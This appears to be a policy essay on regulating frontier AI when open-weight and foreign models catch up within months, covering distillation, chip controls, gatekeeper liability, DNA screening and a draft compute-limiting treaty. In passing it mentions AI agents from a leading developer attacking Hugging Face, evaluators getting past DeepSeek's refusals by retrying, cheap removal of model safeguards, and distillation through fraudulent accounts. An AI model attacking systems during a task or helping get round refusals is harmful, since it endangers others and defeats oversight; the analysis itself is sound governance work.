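A law that binds only the largest developers can fail to control a dangerous capability in two ways. First, smaller developers eventually learn to build what only the leaders could build before, and some publish the weights. Second, a company may build a model with the same capability in a country where the regulator has no power. In 2026 the two problems overlapped, because Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released most of the leading open-weight models.

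### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They take an open-weight model's test score and find the first closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) that scored as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

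*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

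The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the model four months behind in hacking, but six months behind overall, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures and compares models on the day their weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

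| Open-weight model | Measured by | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the leaders | Epoch AI | General | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 2 |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General | 6 |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's 2026 result showed a smaller gap in hacking than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. A year earlier, the general gap on its index had been about three months.

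The true lead is probably larger than some of these figures suggest. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a public science exam, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The figures also rely on public release dates, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

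Using a given capability also becomes much cheaper. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later, on hacking tasks that both always solved. Each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The calculation uses advertised prices, so the real computing costs may differ. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

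The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability also falls. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model with almost the same score, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about an eighth as much compute. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a rate of decline, and DeepSeek may have saved compute by learning from other companies' models.

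### What does the lag leave of a rule?

If the law makes leading developers block requests for help with hacking, a criminal can wait for an open-weight model that doesn't block them. AISI describes this wait of four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare. It found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests on open-weight models, and it got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by trying again.

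Suppose a new hacking capability would let criminals do €10 million of damage a month for two years, or €240 million in total. Safeguards that hold only until open-weight models catch up prevent €40 million of this with a four-month lag and €70 million with a seven-month lag. If defenders use the interval to repair half of the vulnerable software, the damage prevented rises to €140 million or €155 million. In this example, what defenders do with the time matters much more than three extra months of it. (The next section discusses how governments can use it.)

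A rule can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare before other developers catch up. Suppose a safety test delays a model's release by two months, while other developers, working independently, are six months behind. If defenders have to wait for the public release, they get four months to prepare instead of six. Giving them access during the test would avoid this.

Fines are too slow to protect anyone in the interval before open-weight models catch up with a new model. If the Commission opened a case on the day the model was released and took 13 months to impose a fine, as it did with Apple and Meta, open-weight models would catch up six to nine months before the fine. The fine could still deter the developer from skipping precautions on its next model.

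Safeguards on frontier models are still useful while open-weight models lag behind. In July 2026 CAISI compared how far models could get in building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some of their safeguards turned off. A criminal who has to use GLM-5.2 because the other models refuse loses about half or more of the available capability. That gap helps against ordinary crime, but it would matter little if an open-weight model became good enough to help make a biological weapon and no defence existed.

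The companies catching up may also fall outside the law. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, far below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. CAISI says that revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, Z.ai would pass $500 million in 2028 and meet the states' revenue test from 2029.

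### Distillation, theft and distributed training

How much a rule on leading developers slows other developers depends on how the others catch up. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions.

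The alleged campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account might have looked like an ordinary customer's. They could also have been inexpensive. If each answer was 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, at $25 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost about $400,000.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also attributes it to smuggled chips and computers rented in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their gains.

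Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking. The Decoder connects this result to US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. A distilled model might well be weak where the original refuses to answer. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills.

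Stealing the weights would remove the lag. A 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack the security of model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into data centres. Weights can also leak through a developer's customers. In January 2024, an employee at one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model, and other people were soon running it at home.

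A regulator can reduce distillation and theft by requiring large developers to detect suspicious bulk use and protect their weights. Distributed training is harder to deal with, because a group that splits the work among computers in many places would not need one large data centre that a government could find. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, on computers across three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, about a hundredth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Distributed training is therefore not yet an obvious route to the frontier, but the computing needed for any fixed capability keeps falling.

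### Developers in other countries

A regulator's power over a foreign developer comes mainly from controlling a market where the developer wants to sell. The EU and the American states apply their laws to models offered in their territory, so a company that moves its head office abroad is still covered if it keeps its customers in that territory. Moving could help it escape rules on training and internal testing, because laws about products on the market may not cover those activities.

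Leaving the market is expensive. Suppose the company with $40 billion in revenue earns 20% of it in the EU, and half of that is profit. Leaving would cost it $4 billion a year. In the earlier example, a safety test that delayed a release by 30 days cost it about $165 million. Even four such delays a year would cost $660 million, so the company would stay.

Most threats by large companies to leave a market are hard to believe. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Withholding one product is a more believable threat, because the company gives up less. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its new Llama models that handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It earned little directly from those models because it gave them away.

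Legal scholar Anu Bradford's work on the "Brussels effect" helps explain when a rule spreads beyond the market where it applies. Companies follow a strict rule everywhere if making separate versions for each market would cost more. A developer can cheaply switch off one feature for European users, but it usually trains one model for the whole world. Requiring developers to test that model before release is therefore more likely to improve safety elsewhere than restricting its outputs for European users.

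Smaller countries have less leverage over foreign developers. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that only a handful of states can enforce digital rules abroad. They advise the rest to work together on international technical standards, where most national bodies have one vote each, and to regulate local businesses that build products on foreign models. A country can fine a local bank for using an unsafe model even if it cannot fine the model's developer. Hacker and colleagues accept that this does not deal with every risk; rules for banks, for instance, would not deter a criminal who downloads the model.

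Market access also gives regulators less power over a developer that publishes its weights. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company of Z.ai's size up to €15 million, roughly 15% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. But if Z.ai had few European sales and no European assets, it could ignore the fine, as Clearview has ignored its own fines. Europeans could keep running copies of Z.ai's models whatever the Commission decided.

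The Chinese government could punish Z.ai much more easily. In July 2021, days after the taxi app Didi listed its shares in New York, Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove the app, and a year later they fined the company about $1.2 billion. The threat of such penalties could therefore deter Chinese AI companies from doing what foreign regulators want to prevent, but only if China's government wants to prevent it too.

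Governments don't always use the power they have at home either. Amazon is an American company with plenty of assets, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk had so far left out open models. Stopping American companies from publishing weights might achieve little on its own, because on Raschka's figures the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one.

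### Threats between states

A government that cannot deter a foreign developer could threaten the state behind it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would hold back from trying to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

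Unlike a fine, sabotage deters mainly by taking away the gain. Let V be the value of winning to the state, K the cost of trying, and q the chance that rivals stop the project. The state gives up if

(1 − q) × V < K.

If winning is worth twice the cost, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 50% to deter an attempt. If it is worth 20 times the cost, the chance has to exceed 95%. So leaders who believe that advanced AI would let them dominate the world are very hard to deter with threats of sabotage, but rivals who share that belief have more reason to carry out those threats.

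Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that such a system is stable only if states can see and damage one another's projects. Both are probably possible while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Security must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and sabotage it. A developer that followed advice to protect its weights from the most capable foreign spies could therefore weaken this kind of deterrence.

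Barnett and Scher think the arrangement has the advantages of slowing AI development and needing little cooperation. They rate the risk of misuse as low but the risk of war as high, and prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt AI development. War could start by mistake, since nobody knows how close to dominance a project must be before a rival should attack, and ordinary commercial training may look like such a project from outside. A state may also retaliate if its data centre is attacked.

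Sabotage can also drive a project into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit far more resources to a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI project could similarly move underground or spread its training over many sites, which would make the next attack harder.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states have less to gain from a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than its supporters believe. AGI means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

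| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

The numbers represent only which outcomes a state prefers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing endangers the winner too, through loss of control over its own AI or a preventive attack by the loser. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing by 1.5. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back too, but racing is still the better choice if the rival races. Each state would therefore hold back if it trusted the other to do so. A threat of sabotage could reduce the value of racing by the same amount, but it might also convince the rival that a conflict has already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly favour cooperation but do not rule out carefully designed deterrence.

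### Buying time or moving the danger?

People who accept these facts about the lag can still disagree about whether to regulate the leaders. Supporters think that deterring the few companies at the frontier gives everyone else time to prepare. Critics think it lets developers who are harder to deter take the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei making a version of the critics' point. He wrote that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

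How soon that would happen depends on the size of the slowdown. If the leaders are L months ahead and a rule cuts their rate of progress by a share σ while followers continue at full speed, the lead lasts L/σ months.

| Slowdown | Four-month lead lasts | Seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 months | 70 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| Complete halt | 4 months | 7 months |

Publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents should slow research by much less than 10%, so the critics' argument is weak against most laws now in force. It is much stronger against a long halt that binds only one country's companies. A rule that delays releases without slowing research would not use up the technical lead in this way, though the companies could lose customers.

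However, followers may slow down too. If they depend on distilling the leaders' models, they slow down when the leaders release less or guard their models better. They also need advanced chips, which Qian considers the main constraint on Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia had allegedly delayed Z.ai's releases, and that these rules and new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. If this trade-press forecast proves right, it will support the view that governments can slow the followers too.

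Qian's objection to the critics is partly about politics. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody gave a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", no lead will ever be large enough to justify regulation.

The companies' first pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, much less than a four-month lead, so they do not show whether rules on large developers still work when capabilities spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 64 days of the frontier that autumn, but Anthropic had released a stronger model by December. Meta's Llama 3.1 had also come within 71 days of the frontier in 2024, without any comparable pause.

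Overall, the case for using rules to gain time looks stronger for rules that take developers weeks to comply with, provided that somebody uses the time gained. The case also depends on the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside a leading developer, and better testing there could have prevented the attack even if open-weight models had been only a day behind. Against misuse by the public, the same rules start to become less effective as soon as someone publishes a comparable model.

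## What can governments do about actors they cannot deter?

A government that cannot deter someone with threats may still be able to make the act harder to carry out, an approach called denial. Denial works whether or not the person fears prison, owns anything or lives within a court's jurisdiction, so it suits the hobbyists, anonymous developers and determined attackers whom sanctions tend not to deter.

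In the earlier example, ten undeterred attackers each had a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year, so the chance of at least one successful attack was about 40%. If denial stopped four out of five attempts that would otherwise succeed, each attacker's chance would fall to 1% and the overall chance to about 10%. That would be a large improvement, but a 10% yearly chance of a mass attack is still far too high, so governments also need defences that limit the damage.

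Private companies supply much of what these actors need, such as chips, rented servers, downloads, payments and laboratory-made DNA. Because these companies have offices and assets, and earn little from any one dangerous customer, a regulator can often deter them from helping someone it cannot deter directly.

### Companies that can refuse to help

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman named this strategy gatekeeper liability and defined it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a fraudulent client's books. Closing Megaupload also relied on an intermediary, but a gatekeeper rule normally leaves the intermediary in business and makes it turn some customers away.

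*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeeper liability. The first is that practical penalties cannot deter serious misconduct, and the second is that gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to stop it. Gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers look for other suppliers, and to detect it at reasonable cost.

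A gatekeeper rule for AI works best when there are few gatekeepers, they can recognise misuse and customers cannot easily go elsewhere. Suppose each supplier independently refuses a dangerous order 80% of the time. Someone who tries one supplier has a 20% chance of getting the order filled, but someone who tries ten has an 89% chance. Suppliers could reduce that chance by telling one another about the orders they refuse.

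Heavy liability can also make gatekeepers refuse too much. If a website earns €5 a year from an account, and one account in 10,000 leads to a €100,000 penalty, the expected penalty is €10 per account. The site would do better to close every account it cannot check, although almost all are harmless. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that such liability makes companies less willing to host other people's material.

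A badly written rule can discourage companies from looking for misuse. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability because a court believed it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held its rival Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy did screen messages. Congress overrode the second decision a year later. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the same problem by letting hosts search for illegal material without losing their protection from liability, as long as they act on what they find.

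The six gatekeepers below differ in how well they meet the conditions. The chip market shares come from *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers.

| Gatekeeper | How many | What it can see | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | Nvidia has 80–95% of AI chip design; TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips | The buyer, but not what the chips compute | Smuggling, renting, more efficient methods |
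| Cloud providers | Three very large American ones and many smaller ones | The account and the amount of computing | Foreign providers, stolen accounts, home computers |
| Model hosts | A few large sites | The uploaded file and its description | Other sites, direct file sharing |
| App stores | Two main ones for phones | The app and how it advertises itself | Websites |
| Payment firms | A few card networks | Who receives the money | Cryptocurrency, free tools |
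| DNA-synthesis companies | Dozens | The customer and the sequence ordered | Companies that do not screen, laboratory machines that make DNA |

### Chips and rented computing

Chips are easier to control than software because nobody can copy them for free. Curl and Rozenshtein add that regulators can count chips and measure their speed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the policy keeps changing. By March 2026, the Trump administration had said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips in China.

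Smugglers have evaded export controls on AI chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, called for exported chips to be able to reveal their location. This could help governments find smuggled chips, but not learn what their owners do with them.

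The controls may still slow some developers, as the reported delays at Z.ai suggest. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that they also encourage other countries to make their own chips and developers to find ways to use fewer. DeepSeek's efficient models may be partly a result of this pressure. Chip controls are also blunt, since a medical researcher and a weapons designer can use the same chip. Most importantly, they affect who can train a leading model but do almost nothing about someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

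Cloud providers can be more selective. They already measure each customer's use for billing, and can cut off a customer at once. A 2021 executive order directed the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. In 2024 the department proposed detailed rules, which would also have required reports on foreign customers who train large models with dangerous cyber capabilities. In March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein still described the identity requirement as "in flux", so there is little evidence of how well it would work.

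Identity checks would not stop people who use someone else's account. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and make harmful images. In February 2025 it named four of the accused, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company could block the accounts and seize a website the group used, but only after the misuse had begun.

Monitoring cloud customers for suspicious behaviour would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, ten of whom plan serious harm, and its software flags 90% of those ten and 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine dangerous customers and about 10,000 innocent ones. Investigating all of them would be expensive and intrusive, and could expose companies' trade secrets. Checking only the few customers who rent enough computing to train a large model is more practical, but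 would miss people who run a downloaded model, which takes only one server.

### Downloads, apps and payments

Model-hosting sites can remove a dangerous model before casual users find it. Under the Digital Services Act, they must provide a way to report illegal content and can become liable if they know about it and leave it up. Illegal content plausibly includes a model made to produce the sexual images that the EU has banned. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the model that made them.

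Models that imitate a particular person are easy to recognise, because their uploaders usually advertise who the model imitates. Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford counted almost 35,000 of them in 2025, with nearly 15 million downloads. In May that year Civitai, the main site for such models, banned those depicting real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. Two months later the news site 404 Media found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Other models are harder to judge, since one that answers questions about viruses could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon.

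Apple and Google review the apps in their stores, and their policies ban apps that make images of people appearing undressed. The Digital Services Act requires both stores to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content. But in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 apps that could make such images on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Apple removed 28 after the group complained, and Google suspended others. Both companies take a share of many apps' sales, so they may not have enough incentive to search thoroughly for these apps, and weak incentives are one of Kraakman's conditions for imposing liability. Removing an app would mostly stop casual users, because the same tool can run on a website.

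Payment companies are better gatekeepers for tools that people sell. MacCarthy (2010), writing about payment companies' responsibility for illegal online business, summarises the argument that intermediaries can find wrongdoers whom governments cannot. The evidence comes from other trades. Levchenko et al. (2011) found that a handful of banks handled payments for about 95% of the medicines, software and imitation goods advertised in the spam they studied. Closing accounts at those banks could therefore disrupt sellers whom nobody had identified.

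Card companies can also force quick changes. When Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after reports of abuse videos there, the site took down millions of videos from unverified users within days. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked payment companies to do more against sellers of fake sexual images. Sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, though they probably lose customers by doing so. A hobbyist who gives a model away has no payments to block.

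Payment companies' ability to act this quickly is also worrying. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements, and both did so. A federal appeals court found that the sheriff had probably violated the First Amendment by threatening the companies over lawful speech as well as crime. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that making firms act as enforcers gives overstretched regulators useful tools but creates unaccountable authority if the arrangement is badly designed. A customer who loses an account should at least learn why and be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

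### Screening DNA orders

Someone planning a biological attack would need materials as well as advice, so a company that makes DNA to order could stop a plan that an AI model had helped with. Many such companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise the framework. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory, and the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would impose similar duties in the EU.

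Tests of screening have had mixed results. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies supplied them. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening can improve quickly once someone finds a weakness, but only in companies that install the update.

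If screening is voluntary, a determined buyer can find a company that does not screen. Compulsory screening in the main producing countries would close much of this gap, and the burden on legitimate research should be small if companies clear most orders automatically. DNA synthesis comes closer to meeting Kraakman's conditions than most of the other services, because the company sees the dangerous item itself before sending it. But a growing number of laboratories can make DNA on their own machines, so screening would have to cover those machines too.

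### Duties before a model leaves the developer

Large developers are also gatekeepers, because small actors often misuse models that large developers built. Unlike a host or a payment company, a developer can act before anyone else has the model's weights. Three duties are especially useful: protecting the weights from theft, testing a model before publishing its weights, and widening access gradually.

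The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to secure both the models and the computers that hold them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but largely lets them decide how strong that security should be. A regulator could go further by hiring outside experts to try to break in. These protections place little burden on the public because people can still use the models normally.

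Removing a model's safeguards can cost less than $200, so a test before open release has to measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran such a test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it remained below the company's "High" danger level and added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI was judging its own product, and no law would have required it to cancel the release if the result had been worse.

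Developers may also be able to make models permanently harder to misuse. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably harm its other abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The experiment also used a model with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

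Staged access gives a developer time to notice problems. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. With today's models, a developer can first offer access through its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model. It can decide later whether to publish the weights. Software companies and health agencies could use this period to prepare. Who gets early access matters, because a large bank may receive a powerful tool for finding its own weaknesses months before a small hospital does.

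### Preparing for misuse that will happen anyway

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, because restrictions on attackers encourage workarounds and can take useful abilities away from everyone else. They borrow the programmer Vitalik Buterin's comparison to armouring sheep instead of pulling wolves' teeth. Defences also protect against unidentified attackers and against models from countries that ignore the rules.

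Defenders against hacking can use the same AI abilities as attackers. At a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task. If governments paid for such searches while the newest models were still under their developers' control, software companies could fix many flaws before open-weight models became as capable.

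Finding a security flaw is often easier than getting the fix installed. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Many computers were still vulnerable because nobody had installed the patch. Governments therefore need to help hospitals and utilities update faster, including by replacing equipment too old to update. This becomes more urgent as AI models get better at turning published patches into attacks.

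People targeted with fake sexual images can use a service called StopNCII to create a digital fingerprint of an image on their own device. Participating websites can then block copies without receiving the image itself. The service cannot block an image the victim has never seen, or one on a site that does not take part.

Governments can defend against biological threats by testing wastewater for new diseases, improving ventilation, stockpiling protective masks and preparing to make vaccines quickly. The first authorisation of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. One modelling study estimated that having vaccines in 100 days would have saved about 8.3 million more lives by the end of 2021. These preparations are worth making for natural diseases alone, so governments can justify them without predicting an AI-assisted attack.

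Barnett and Scher doubt that defence will be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Even where defence would eventually win, an attacker may get a new ability before defenders are ready. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but it still matters, since a vaccine could halve the deaths after every earlier safeguard has failed.

### Limiting unmonitored computing

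The strictest form of denial would stop developers from creating more dangerous models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

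The draft would require any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. It also limits training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception |
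| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

A group that stayed below the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly, since sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The upper limit of 10^24 operations is low by current standards. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5 is almost six times as high.

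Countries would have 120 days to find and gather their larger groups of chips. They would update a register of these chips every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the facility for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and either could refuse approval. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, power use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

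Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, to keep the same control over abilities, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, and to check compliance by interviewing the researchers, who they think number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

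Even this treaty would not stop people from misusing models they already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the upper limit and accept that nobody can recall those with published weights. The cap on further training would prevent large improvements to these models but not the removal of their safeguards. At $2 an hour, $200 rents an H100 for 100 hours, enough for at most about 4 × 10^20 operations, which is far below the lower limit.

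### Surveillance, research and power

Governments could abuse the power to track chips, inspect training and question scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and they propose narrow legal powers, international control and transparency. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive without the treaty. Anyone else would be accepting the definite drawbacks of new surveillance for a doubtful benefit.

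The treaty would also greatly hinder research. A university with more than 16 linked H100s would have to put them under monitoring, and a scientist with a new training method could not use it in a run above 10^22 operations until officials added it to the approved list. Scher and colleagues would exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the treaty is meant to stop improvements in general methods, which include some of the most useful discoveries. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here because better methods would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective.

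At first, only the United States and China would control the treaty, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that a small group can act quickly and that other countries could join later. The countries left out would still have to trust those two not to use inspections and refusals to protect their own industries. Milder controls carry a similar risk. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials who can cut off cloud computing might use that power against companies the governing party dislikes.

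The treaty would also raise the problem of deterrence again, this time between states. A country that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt its AI projects. These threats would work only if the coalition's members were willing to accept the consequences of carrying them out. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

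Barnett and Scher suggest that governments build an "Off Switch" before deciding whether to halt dangerous AI development. By this they mean the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop such development on request. It would include a register of large computing clusters and reliable inspection methods. Preparing first would avoid most of the immediate harm to research, but it would give governments some of the surveillance powers straight away. Waiting also has a drawback, because chips become harder to trace as they spread.
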